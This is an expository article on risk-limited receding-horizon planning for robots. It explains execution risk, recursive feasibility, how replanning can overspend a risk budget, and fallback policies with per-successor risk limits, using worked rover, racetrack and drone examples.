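# Receding-horizon planning under risk limits and whether it can keep a policy feasible

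## The planning problem and what it means for a policy to be feasible

In receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control, an agent plans the next few steps, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. Engineers use it to control walking robots, quadrotors and trucks. Often the agent must also keep the probability of a crash or other disaster over the whole run below a limit fixed beforehand. NASA applied a limit of this kind to its Mars Exploration Rovers. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that ground operators decided whether to correct a spacecraft's course before it entered the atmosphere by comparing the probability of a safe landing with a threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Receding-horizon planning is poorly suited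 to such limits because they cover the whole run, while the planner considers only part of it at a time.

### The model and the risk limit

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The next state follows at random, with known *transition probabilities*, and each transition brings a numerical *reward*. The agent tries to maximize the expected total reward.

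In an invented example, a rover has two moves left before dark. The first move crosses a field of rocks and leaves the rover on firm ground with probability 0.78, in loose sand with probability 0.20, and tipped over with probability 0.02. From firm ground, it can take a gentle route, worth 5 points of reward with a 0.01 chance of tipping over, or a steep one, worth 8 points with a 0.03 chance. From the sand, it can drive on for 5 points with a 0.10 chance of tipping over, or stay put, which is safe and earns nothing. If the rover tips over, it gets no reward for that move and its run ends.

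A *history* is the sequence of states and actions so far, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The rover's policy therefore covers both firm ground and sand, though the rover meets at most one of them in any run. In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) let the action depend on the whole history, not just the present state, because the past matters in the problems they had in mind. For example, an underwater vehicle's position becomes less certain over time, so the risk of passing a given rock depends on how the vehicle got there.

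Some states are failure states, and entering one ends the mission. A *chance constraint* caps the probability that this ever happens:

$$\Pr\left(\text{at least one of } s_1,\dots,s_T \text{ is a failure state} \mid s_0,\pi\right)\le \delta .$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $\pi$ is the policy, $\delta$ is the limit, and the *full horizon* $T$ is the number of steps over which the limit must hold. (Ayton and Williams let the limit rise with the expected reward, but we keep it constant for now.) A policy that satisfies the constraint is *feasible*. For the rover, let $T=2$ and $\delta=0.05$.

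Much of the control literature instead caps the probability of failure at each step separately, which is easier to compute with. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, worked out how restrictive this approach becomes when it has to protect a whole mission. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A planner that uses this bound to keep the risk of failure over 100 steps under 5% must hold each step to 0.05%. On long missions, the per-step limit therefore allows almost no risk.

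### Execution risk

*Execution risk* is the probability, given the history so far and the policy, that the agent will fail at some later step up to $T$. Ayton and Williams took the notion over from Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, who derived it for agents that cannot observe their state directly. When the agent does observe its state, the calculation is a short recursion. At the end of the run nothing more can go wrong, so $er(h_T,\pi)=0$. Before that,

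$$er(h_t,\pi)=r(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{s_{t+1}\ \text{safe}}p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)\;er(h_{t+1},\pi),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the policy gives after it, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability that this action leads straight to failure. Risk now equals the immediate failure probability plus the execution risk of each safe successor, weighted by the probability of getting there. The weights add up to $1-r$ and not to 1, since a run that has already failed can't fail again.

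The calculation goes backwards from the end. Suppose the policy is to take the gentle route from firm ground and to drive on in the sand. With one move left, the execution risk is 0.01 on firm ground and 0.10 in the sand. One step earlier it is

$$0.02+0.78\times0.01+0.20\times0.10=0.0478,$$

just inside the limit. The rover has four policies in all:

| On firm ground | In the sand | Execution risk at the start | Expected reward | Feasible at 0.05? |
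|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | stay | 0.0278 | 3.86 | yes |
| gentle | drive on | 0.0478 | 4.76 | yes |
| steep | stay | 0.0434 | 6.05 | yes |
| steep | drive on | 0.0634 | 6.95 | no |

The policy with the highest reward breaks the risk limit, and the best feasible policy takes the steep route and stays put in the sand. Whether a rover in the sand may drive on therefore depends on what it would have done on firm ground, even though it will never be on firm ground in this run. Unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process, the best action can't be chosen separately for each state. Ayton and Williams give this coupling between states as the reason exact methods scale badly.

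The steep-and-stay policy also leaves 0.0066 of the allowance unused. If the rover chose at random to drive on out of the sand 33% of the time, the risk would be 0.05 and the expected reward 6.35. As *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) points out, probabilistic constraints generally require randomised policies, and a constraint on the whole trajectory may also require a policy with memory. Ayton and Williams still use deterministic policies, which they consider easier to interpret and repeat. Finding the best randomised policy takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but the deterministic version is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

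A feasible policy can still lead to a state where the risk exceeds the limit. Under the gentle-and-drive-on policy, a rover that ends up in the sand faces a risk of 0.10, twice the limit. The policy remains feasible because the limit applies only to the probability at the start. Wang and Gros note that, in general, meeting the limit at the start guarantees nothing about the rest of the run after an unlucky outcome. The probability of success stays constant only on average, which for the rover is $0.78\times0.99+0.20\times0.90=0.9522=1-0.0478$. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) criticize this kind of assurance in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, remarking that good odds against a puncture at the start of a journey are useless to a driver who has just had one. A stricter limit that applies after every history would rule out the gentle-and-drive-on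 policy.

### Failure as an expected cost

The chance constraint can be expressed as a limit on expected cost by assigning a cost of 1 to entering a failure state and 0 to everything else. Because failure ends the run, each run costs either 1 or 0, so the expected cost is the probability of failure. The planner now has to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost under the limit. This is a *constrained Markov decision process*, for which linear programming and dynamic programming methods already exist.

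The trick of using expected cost as the probability of failure depends on each run ending at its first failure. Suppose instead that the rover can drive out of the forbidden region, and that 5% of runs enter it once, for three steps. The expected cost is then 0.15, three times the probability of ever entering. Ono and colleagues accept this overestimate, which errs on the safe side by Boole's inequality and is small (of the order of $\delta^2$) when failures at different steps are independent, unlike in this example. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact alternative, which adds to the state a binary variable recording whether the agent has ever entered the forbidden region, so that the constraint applies only to the final state.

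Schmid and colleagues also warn that a policy can stay within the failure limit and still include deliberate failures. In their simulated delivery task, the robot had to arrive safely with probability 0.6 at the lowest actuation cost. The standard formulation produced a policy that sometimes abandoned the delivery because failed trips had a low actuation cost. Their remedy is to count only the cost of successful trips, which reduced the average cost of those trips from 21.8 to 19.7.

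### Planning over a window

For the rover, it is easy to list every policy and choose one. In general, there are too many histories to do this. If there are $|A|$ actions and each has up to $B$ outcomes, a search to the full horizon $T$ may have to examine roughly $(|A|B)^T$ histories. With four actions and three outcomes each, that is 144 for two steps, about 250,000 for five, and $3.8\times10^{21}$ for twenty. *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same growth in planning for road traffic, where the number of possible manoeuvre sequences explodes as the prediction gets longer.

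When many histories lead to the same states, a planner can avoid this problem by computing over states and ignoring how the agent reached them. Ono and colleagues did so for a Mars landing problem with four million states at each step. This doesn't help much when the risk depends on the route taken, or when working out the outcomes of even a single action takes a lot of computation. Ayton and Williams had both difficulties.

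Receding-horizon planning avoids the long search by not looking so far. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes the loop:

1. The agent estimates its current state.
2. It solves the planning problem over the next $N$ steps, where $N$, the *planning window*, is smaller than $T$.
3. It carries out the first action of the solution.
4. It takes new measurements, moves the window forward by one step and starts again.

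The later actions in each plan are forecasts, which the agent can drop. With a five-step window, the twenty-step problem above needs about 250,000 histories per plan, or about five million in total.

Replanning also lets the planner use new observations. A plan that ignores all future observations must allow for everything that could happen in the meantime. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares this to finding one's way with closed eyes. Lee distinguishes the receding horizon from a *shrinking* one, where every plan runs to the same fixed deadline, so each plan is shorter than the last. A shrinking horizon also uses new observations, but its first plan must cover all $T$ steps.

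### Three claims under one word

"Feasible" can describe the current plan, the planning problems the planner will have to solve later, or the policy that results from replanning. People often confuse these meanings.

The current plan is only claimed to meet the limit within its window. Lee gives the example of a cart that approaches a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.25 metres to stop, but only 0.15 metres remain before the safety line. If the planner looks only a tenth of a second ahead, full braking is an acceptable plan because the cart covers 0.09 metres in that time. At the next planning step, the cart is still moving at 0.8 metres per second with 0.06 metres left, and it will cover at least 0.07 metres in the next tenth of a second. The planning problem then has no solution, and no choice of first action would have prevented this.

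A planner has *recursive feasibility* if, whenever its problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The cart's planner lacks this property. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) gives nearly the same definition and addresses recursive feasibility before whether the controlled system satisfies its constraints. Random outcomes make recursive feasibility hard to guarantee. In *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023) attribute the difficulty to the chance constraint, which permits some violations by design, so the system can drift to a state where the next problem has no solution.

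The rover can lose recursive feasibility after a single move. Suppose it plans with a window of one move and a risk limit of 0.05 each time, and cannot stay put in the sand. The first move has a risk of 0.02, which is within the limit. One time in five, the rover then stands in the sand, where its only action has a risk of 0.10, so the planning problem has no solution. Yet taking the gentle route on firm ground and driving on in the sand is a feasible policy over the full horizon, with a total risk of 0.0478. An unsolvable problem in the middle of a run therefore does not prove that the agent has broken its overall limit.

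Finding a solution at every step also doesn't guarantee that the policy produced by replanning stays under $\delta$ over all $T$ steps. Huang and colleagues show this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves and a limit of 0.10 on the probability of crashing. The first curve carries a 10% risk at 100 mph and the second a 10% risk at 90 mph; both are safe at 70. The planner first chooses 100 mph for the first curve and 70 for the second, for a total risk of 0.10. If the car gets through the first curve, the planner applies the full 0.10 limit to the second and raises the planned speed to 90. A solution always exists because the car can take either curve at 70, and each plan meets the limit when it is made. But the overall probability of a crash is $0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19$.

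Careful authors therefore prove recursive feasibility and satisfaction of the chance constraints separately. Köhler and colleagues list them as distinct requirements for a controller, and a theorem in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) has a separate conclusion for each.

Ayton and Williams state that the basic loop can guarantee the risk limit over the window, but cannot guarantee feasibility without an estimate of later risk. The question is whether an agent that plans $N$ steps at a time can still be sure of staying under its limit over all $T$, and how much extra planning that takes. Researchers have pursued four main answers. The simplest is to replan regardless and accept a guarantee that covers only the current window. The second is to compute a fallback policy in advance, such as an emergency stop, and allow only actions after which the agent can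 still switch to it at a known and acceptable risk. The third is to keep one risk budget for the whole run and subtract each action's risk from it, so that the budget does not reset with each window; Huang and colleagues combine such a budget with an emergency stop. The fourth is to search to the full horizon, as the algorithm of Santana and colleagues does, using estimates of future risk to discard branches that are too dangerous before exploring them in full.

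## Replanning under the same short-term risk limit each time

The simplest of the four answers is to run the basic loop unchanged, with the same limit on the probability of failure in every window. The planner does not track the risk already taken or estimate the risk beyond the window.

*Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes such a planner for a jointed robot among moving obstacles. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026), Enwerem, Baras and Belta simulated a robot that had to push an object into a partly filled slot without knowing exactly where the slot was. Their limit applies to the average safety margin in the worst 5% of outcomes, which implies at least a 95% chance that a plan stays safe throughout its window. The robot succeeded in 82% of trials with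 no contact violations, compared with 50% for a chance-constrained planner that used a single estimate of the slot's position.

### The case for it

Replanning saves a lot of computation. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008) surveys planners for agents that observe their state only partly. A planner that computes a whole policy in advance must decide what to do in every situation that could arise. This often takes more than an hour for a large problem, and a small change in the environment can require hours or days of recomputing. A planner that works during the run needs to consider only the situations reachable from the current one, and it can use each new observation as it arrives.

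A short window also limits prediction errors. When a learned model predicts many steps ahead, it takes its own imperfect predictions as input, so the errors compound (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*).

If there is no risk limit, theory also supports the short window. Suppose that a reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is below 1. The planner searches $N$ steps ahead and uses a rough estimate for all the reward after that, which is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Ross and colleagues cite a theorem that the planner's estimate for the present situation is then wrong by at most

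$$\gamma^N\varepsilon .$$

Each step back from the end of the search multiplies the error by $\gamma$, and averaging over outcomes or choosing the best action cannot enlarge it. With $\gamma=0.9$, a 20-step window shrinks the error to 12% of its original size.

That theorem concerns the estimate. For the policy that results from replanning, *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) proves that the loss of reward, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

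$$\frac{2\gamma^N\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^N}.$$

The planner may overestimate the value of its chosen plan by $\gamma^N\varepsilon$ and underestimate the value of the best plan by the same amount, so it loses at most $2\gamma^N\varepsilon$ over one window. Each later window's loss is discounted by another factor of $\gamma^N$, so the losses form a geometric series. If $\varepsilon$ is 10 points, the 20-step planner loses at most 2.8 points in total. A longer window lowers this bound, and in principle the planner can get as close to the best policy as its computing time allows.

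### Why the bound does not cover risk

Both formulas need $\gamma$ to be less than 1, but failure probability is normally undiscounted. A crash at step 60 is as bad as one at step 1, and the recursion for execution risk contains no $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, the first bound equals $\varepsilon$ however long the window is, and the second divides by zero. Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, remark that the theory for optimizing the probability of an event, such as never leaving a safe set, was much less complete than that for ordinary accumulated costs.

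One could discount failures anyway, but the result would no longer be a probability. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash that is certain to happen at step 300 counts as $0.99^{300}\approx0.049$, which is within a limit of 0.05. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead discounts the probability of reaching a goal safely. This makes a likely success look unlikely when the goal is far away, but the error is on the cautious side, so the discounted value is still a certified lower bound. The paper also offers a correction for the discount, but the corrected value is not certified as a lower bound.

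A risk limit is also a threshold, so an error that hardly affects the reward can make a policy infeasible. The rover's gentle-and-drive-on policy had a total risk of 0.0478 under a limit of 0.05. Suppose the true probability of the rover tipping over as it drives out of the sand is 0.12, not the 0.10 the planner assumed. The expected reward falls only from 4.76 to 4.74, but the total risk rises to 0.0518, above the limit.

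A constraint can also leave the agent with no allowed action, which never happens without one. If the planner treats such a state as infinitely bad, $\varepsilon$ is infinite and the bounds are useless. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a planner with constraints on the state may first have to change the set of states it works with so that the lookahead problem has a solution.

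### Overspending

Let $\delta$ again be the limit for the whole run of $T$ steps. An obvious way to set the limit for a window is to give each step an equal share, $\delta/T$, so that a window of $N$ steps gets $\delta N/T$. Huang and colleagues show that the total risk can then exceed $\delta$ by a factor of up to $N$. The window's limit applies to all its steps together, so the planner may put the entire risk on the first step and plan to be perfectly safe afterwards. The agent carries out only that first step. The next plan has the full $\delta N/T$ available again and may spend it in the same way. Over the run, the allowances add up to

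$$T\times\frac{\delta N}{T}=\delta N .$$

The excess arises because the windows overlap, with each step appearing in up to $N$ of them. If the agent finished each plan before making a new one, there would be only $T/N$ windows and the allowances would add up to $\delta$, but the agent would lose much of the benefit of replanning.

The racetrack from the previous section is a small example. The run consists of two curves and the window covers both, so $N=T=2$, and with $\delta=0.10$ each window gets $0.10\times2/2=0.10$. The planner can afford one fast curve and picks the first, at 100 mph, leaving the second at a safe 70. If the car gets through, the planner has 0.10 to spend again and raises the second speed to 90. The run can end in three ways:

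| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| crash in the first curve | 0.10 |
| safe in the first curve, crash in the second | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| safe in both | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The probability of a crash is 0.19, nearly twice the limit. It is slightly below $\delta N=0.20$ because a car that crashes in the first curve never reaches the second.

The first plan was feasible because a car that followed it to the end would crash with probability 0.10. Replanning caused the breach because the planner starts counting risk from zero after the first curve, even though getting through that curve gives no information about the second. The limit of 0.10 also has to cover the runs that crashed in the first curve, and the second plan leaves them out.

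On a longer track, the excess can be much larger. Imagine 100 curves, each offering slightly less gain from driving fast than the one before, and suppose that taking any one of them fast uses up a window's whole allowance. The planner always takes the present curve fast and plans to take the others slowly. For $\delta=0.05$, with the window's limit unchanged to the end of the run, the results are:

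| Window $N$ | Limit per window | Sum of the allowances | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

A fixed short-term limit can keep the total risk within the overall limit $\delta$ if it is strict enough. For a controller that enforces its safety limit anew in each of $K$ intervals, *DiffCVaR* (2026) caps the risk in each interval at $1-(1-\delta)^{1/K}$, given that the agent has been safe so far. For 100 intervals and $\delta=0.05$ this is 0.00051, about a tenth of the table's limit for a ten-step window. The whole ten-step plan may then carry only about as much risk as the equal-shares rule allows for one step, which brings back the excessive caution that Wang and Gros found in per-step limits.

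Enwerem and colleagues extend their guarantee from one plan to many with a union bound, which adds up the risk allowed for each plan. At 0.05 per plan, the sum reaches 1 after 20 plans, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The guarantee also assumes an exact solution to each planning problem, which their sampling method only approximates.

Whether the planner's total risk exceeds its limit depends on the environment. If the racetrack's two curves were swapped, the planner would save its risk for the faster second curve, taking the first at 70 mph and the second at 100, for a total risk of exactly 0.10. The racetrack proves only that replanning under a fixed short-term limit can lead to too much total risk. In one of Huang and colleagues' own simulations, which had a single risky event, the planner stayed under its limit.

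### Dead ends

The car on the racetrack can always choose a safe speed. In an environment without such an option, the planning problem can become infeasible before the agent has taken any risk. Imagine a robot that plans one step at a time with a risk limit of 0.05. It can wait outside a corridor, which is safe and earns nothing, or step inside, which is also safe and earns one point. Once it is inside, the door locks, it cannot stay where it is, and every exit carries a 0.20 risk of failure. Because the planner looks only one step ahead, it chooses the corridor to earn the point. At the next step, every action breaks the limit, so the planning problem has no solution.

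Like the rover in the sand, the robot has no acceptable action. The rover's policy could still be feasible because it ended up in the sand only one time in five. The robot faces the exits on every run, so its probability of failure is at least 0.20, four times the limit, whatever it does next. Waiting outside was a feasible policy, but the robot lost that option by taking a step with no immediate risk.

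With a two-step window the robot would stay out, since every plan that enters the corridor would include an exit. But a longer window can still fail in a longer corridor. Suppose the first $N$ steps, including the entry, are riskless and the exits come at step $N+1$. A planner with a window of $N$ steps finds no risk and sends the robot in. The next plan includes the exits, but by then the robot can't turn back. Such a corridor exists for any $N$ smaller than $T$, so no window shorter than the full horizon is safe in every environment. Lengthening the window can also worsen overspending under the equal-shares rule, because the sum of the allowances, $\delta N$, grows with it.

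In *RCSP*, Han and Zhu (2026) studied a similar problem in robot navigation, where a robot enters a passage at a speed that is safe at the time, but a moving obstacle then closes the passage. In 60 simulations of such bottlenecks, a planner modelled on the dynamic window approach, a standard method that compares possible velocities over a short prediction, collided every time. Han and Zhu's own planner samples several possible movements of the obstacles, penalizes commands whose worst outcomes are bad, and passes its choice through a safety filter. It reached the goal in all 60 runs, though each decision took about 0.54 seconds instead of 0.02.

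This is evidence that dead ends matter in realistic settings, but it doesn't show that a longer window would prevent them. Han and Zhu's planner also plans only a short way ahead, and it differs mainly in how it predicts the obstacles. The filter also matters a good deal, since their planner collided in 47% of runs without it. Tuned versions of the standard methods still did better than theirs on a public benchmark not designed around this problem.

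### How long a window is long enough

Planning over a fixed window can avoid dead ends if we know how soon a safety violation will follow. Thomas and colleagues call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. They assume that the violation always comes within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$, of entering an irrecoverable state. A planner with perfect predictions can then avoid all such states by looking only $H^*$ steps beyond its next state. For a car, the time needed to brake to a stop determines $H^*$. The cart in the previous section needed half a second to stop but planned only a tenth of a second ahead.

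The same number allows Thomas and colleagues to use discounted rewards safely. In their method, an agent that enters an unsafe state pays a penalty $C$ at every step from then on. Discounting makes a distant penalty look small, so they raise $C$ to compensate. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is enough that

$$C>\frac{1}{\gamma^{H^*}}-1 .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10 and about 19 if $H^*$ is 300. If the delay has no known upper bound, no finite penalty is guaranteed to be large enough.

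Engineers can often work out a vehicle's stopping time, but $H^*$ is hard to find for many systems. Thomas and colleagues did not know $H^*$ for their simulated walking robots. They tried windows of 5 and 10 steps and kept 10, which worked slightly better. A much longer window would have been more likely to exceed $H^*$, but prediction errors would also have compounded over more steps.

Their argument also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, even a window that covers the whole run can't prevent dead ends if the planner applies the same limit every time. Planning both moves at once would not help the rover that cannot stay put in the sand. Its first problem would have a solution, with a total risk of 0.0478, but one time in five the rover would still land in the sand, where the second problem has no solution.

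Control theorists have reached similar conclusions for systems without randomness. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) review conditions that keep a planner feasible when no rule restricts where its plans may end. One sufficient condition is that from every allowed state, some action leads to another allowed state. The corridor breaks this condition, which Perez and colleagues consider very hard to ensure in general. Some proofs require it only near the target state and rely on a long enough planning window for the other states. Another proof doesn't require it at all, but typically needs a very long window. The paper's own method gives extra weight to the cost of the last steps of each plan. It certifies a set of starting states from which the planner will always find a solution, and this set grows with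 the weight.

A guarantee has to hold in every environment, so the corridor example is enough to prove Ayton and Williams's conclusion that such planners give "no guarantees on feasibility" without estimates of future risk. It does not show how often real environments contain such traps. The racetrack example adds a problem that estimates of future risk would not solve, because the planning window already reaches the end of the run but the planner has no record of the risk it has already taken.

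In the corridor, by contrast, a single penalty of 0.20 for plans whose window ends inside would be enough to make even a one-step planner keep the robot out.

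## Adding a fallback policy that is computed in advance

The penalty of 0.20 that would keep the robot out of the corridor is the lowest probability of failure it can achieve once inside. If a planner has this probability for every state where its window might end, a short window is enough to avoid dead ends. Each plan then has a few steps chosen for their reward, followed by a *fallback policy*, a continuation computed in advance with a known risk. The agent will usually replan before it needs the fallback, but it can always switch to it. Control engineers use the same idea when they make every plan end in a *terminal set*, a region from which they know how to keep the system safe.

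### The minimum future risk

Let $U_t(s)$ be the lowest probability of failure between step $t$ and the full horizon $T$ that any policy can achieve from the safe state $s$. At the end of the run $U_T(s)=0$, and before that

$$U_t(s)=\min_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}p(s'\mid s,a)\,U_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

This is the recursion for execution risk, except that it uses the least risky action instead of the policy's action. When the risk depends on the route taken, the whole history replaces the state $s$.

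After the rover's first move, $U$ is 0.01 on firm ground, where the gentle route is safest, and 0 in the sand, where the rover can stay put. At the start, $U$ is $0.02+0.78\times0.01=0.0278$. For the rover that cannot stay put, $U$ is 0.10 in the sand and 0.0478 at the start, so a limit of 0.04 would leave it with no feasible policy.

Calculating $U$ is simpler than solving the planner's problem because it involves no reward and no limit. The best action in the sand therefore no longer depends on what the rover would have done on firm ground, so ordinary dynamic programming can treat each state separately, working backwards from the end.

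With $U$ in hand, the planner can test any plan for its window. It adds up the risk inside the window and the minimum future risk in each safe state $s$ where the window might end, weighted by the probability of ending there:

$$\Pr(\text{failure within the window})+\sum_{s\ \text{safe}}\Pr(s_{t+N}=s)\,U_{t+N}(s)\le\delta .$$

The left side is the execution risk of a complete policy that follows the plan to the end of the window and then switches to the fallback. If the plan passes the test, this policy is feasible. The test also never rejects a plan that the agent could have completed within the limit, because no continuation has a lower risk than $U$.

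Both facts hold for any window, even one of a single step. Lengthening the corridor no longer makes the planner fail, since $U$ is 0.20 at every point inside it.

A short planning window can still reduce reward. Suppose the racetrack's two curves are swapped, so that the faster one comes second. A planner that considers one curve at a time takes the first one fast, because it could still take the second at a safe 70. If it keeps to the overall risk limit, it then can't take the second curve fast, even though doing so would have earned more reward.

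### The algorithm of Undurti and How

Undurti and How (2010), in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, built a planner on this principle. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot observe its state directly. It plans instead from a *belief*, which gives the probability of each possible state. The limit applies to an expected cost, which can again represent the probability of failure. As Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022) describe it in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent*, the method has an offline part and an online part:

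1. Before the run, the planner learns a cautious policy that tries to keep the cost as low as possible, whatever the reward.
2. During the run, it searches ahead from the current belief to a fixed depth.
3. At the end of each branch, it uses the cautious policy to estimate the cost still to come.
4. It prunes the branches that this estimate shows to be unsafe and looks for reward among the rest.

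The work grew out of planning for teams of human and robotic first responders in a city. On an example problem, the online algorithm produced policies comparable to those of an offline solver for the same kind of constrained problem. This is encouraging because the offline solver prepares for every belief in advance, but it is unclear from one example how the two would compare on larger problems.

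Undurti and How also tried the obvious shortcut of replacing the constraint with a large penalty for breaking it. Even in a relatively simple problem, this did not lead to good solutions. An example adapted from Ayton and Williams shows one reason. An agent chooses once among three actions:

| Reward | Probability of failure | Value with a penalty of $M$ for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | $5-0.01M$ |
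| 6 | 0.02 | $6-0.02M$ |
| 10 | 0.05 | $10-0.05M$ |

Under a risk limit of 0.03, the agent should take the action worth 6. But if the penalty $M$ is below 125, it prefers the action worth 10, which breaks the limit, and if $M$ is above 125, it prefers the action worth 5. No value of $M$ makes it choose correctly. Checking the risk directly against the limit avoids this problem.

### Why the limit has to change after each step

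A planner that passes the lookahead test at the start can still get stuck later, depending on the limit it applies at the next step. Imagine a delivery drone with a limit of 0.05. Taking off is safe, but only then does the drone discover whether the wind is strong or calm, which are equally likely. The least risky way to finish the delivery has a risk of 0.08 in strong wind and 0.02 in calm air. Taking off passes the test, since

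$$0.5\times0.08+0.5\times0.02=0.05 .$$

Even a planner that knows $U$ exactly can fail in either wind condition if it resets the risk limit to 0.05 once the drone is in the air. In strong wind, every plan has a risk of at least 0.08, so the planning problem has no solution. In calm air, the planner may choose a faster route with a risk of 0.05, although the calculation at take-off allowed only 0.02. Even if the drone flies as carefully as possible in strong wind, its total risk is then $0.5\times0.08+0.5\times0.05=0.065$, which is above the 0.05 limit.

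The remedy is to promise each possible successor its own limit before the agent acts. For the drone these limits are 0.08 in strong wind and 0.02 in calm air. In general, a planner with a current limit of $\delta_t$ may take action $a$ if it can find a limit $\delta_{t+1}(s')$ for every safe successor $s'$ such that

$$\delta_{t+1}(s')\ge U_{t+1}(s')\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s_t,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}p(s'\mid s_t,a)\,\delta_{t+1}(s')\le\delta_t .$$

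After the action, the limit promised to the state that the agent has actually reached becomes the new current limit.

Two short inductions prove that this works. One runs forwards and shows that the planner always has a permissible action. Assume that $U_t(s_t)\le\delta_t$, which must hold at the start if any feasible policy exists. The least risky action is then permissible, because the planner can set each successor's risk limit to that state's minimum future risk. Whichever permissible action the planner takes, the next state $s'$ satisfies $U_{t+1}(s')\le\delta_{t+1}(s')$ by the first condition, so the same argument applies again.

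The other induction runs backwards and shows that the total risk stays within the limit. At step $T$ the remaining risk is zero, which is within any limit. Suppose that, from every safe successor, the policy that results from replanning has a risk no greater than the limit set for that successor. The risk one step earlier is the immediate risk plus the weighted average of the successors' risks. By the second condition, this sum is at most $\delta_t$. Repeating the argument back to the start gives a total risk of at most $\delta$.

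One simple way to set the limits is to give each successor a limit equal to the risk of the current plan from that point on, including the fallback. The rest of the old plan is then always a feasible solution. If the current plan's risk is below its own limit, the planner can use the surplus to raise the successors' limits. The rover's steep-and-stay policy leaves a surplus of 0.0066. The probability of surviving the first move is 0.98, so the planner can add 0.0066/0.98 = 0.0067 to each of the limits on firm ground and in the sand.

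The promised limits may be higher or lower than the original one. Under the gentle-and-drive-on policy, the rover in the sand has a limit of 0.10. On the racetrack, the plan to take the first curve at 100 mph leaves a limit of 0 for the second, so the car has to stay at 70 there. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a limit of 0.6. The agent takes an action that destroys it with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns it to where it was. If it survives, its new limit is 0.2, since $0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.6$.

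The planner must fix all these promises together. In their experiments, Brázdil and colleagues instead update the limit after seeing the outcome, assuming that the other outcomes would have carried their minimum risk. When there is a surplus, this can allocate it more than once. For example, a limit of 0.06 leaves the drone a surplus of 0.01. In strong wind, the planner assumes the minimum of 0.02 for calm air and allows a risk of $(0.06-0.5\times0.02)/0.5=0.10$. In calm air, it assumes the minimum of 0.08 for strong wind and allows 0.04. If the drone uses both allowances in full, the total risk is $0.5\times0.10+0.5\times0.04=0.07$, which exceeds the limit.

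Limits on expected cost cause the same problem more generally. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal for the problem that remains. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes unintuitive behaviour in existing constrained planners, both offline and online, to the loss of this property.

A related problem arises when several vehicles share a risk limit. In *A decentralized approach to multi-agent planning in the presence of constraints* (2011), Undurti and How define risk as the probability of violating a constraint and keep it below a threshold for a team of unmanned vehicles. In *Planning under uncertainty and constraints for teams of autonomous agents*, Undurti (2011) found that planning separately for each vehicle was efficient under some assumptions, some of which restricted the risk each vehicle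 could take and so made it harder for the vehicles to adapt when their surroundings changed. Undurti therefore added a consensus procedure that let the vehicles take more risk, and it was effective in earning high reward. A single agent can allot more risk to each possible successor than a team can allot to each vehicle, because only one successor occurs, whereas all the vehicles act.

### Underestimates and overestimates

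A planner often has only an estimate of $U$, and the meaning of the lookahead test's result depends on whether that estimate is too low or too high.

The rover that cannot stay put has a true minimum risk of 0.0478 at the start. Assuming that nothing can go wrong after the first move gives a crude underestimate of 0.02. If the limit were 0.01, this estimate would rule out the move, since the true risk can only be higher. Under a limit of 0.04, however, the move passes even though no feasible policy exists. An underestimate is therefore safe to use for discarding plans, but it cannot guarantee that an unfinished plan will stay within the limit.

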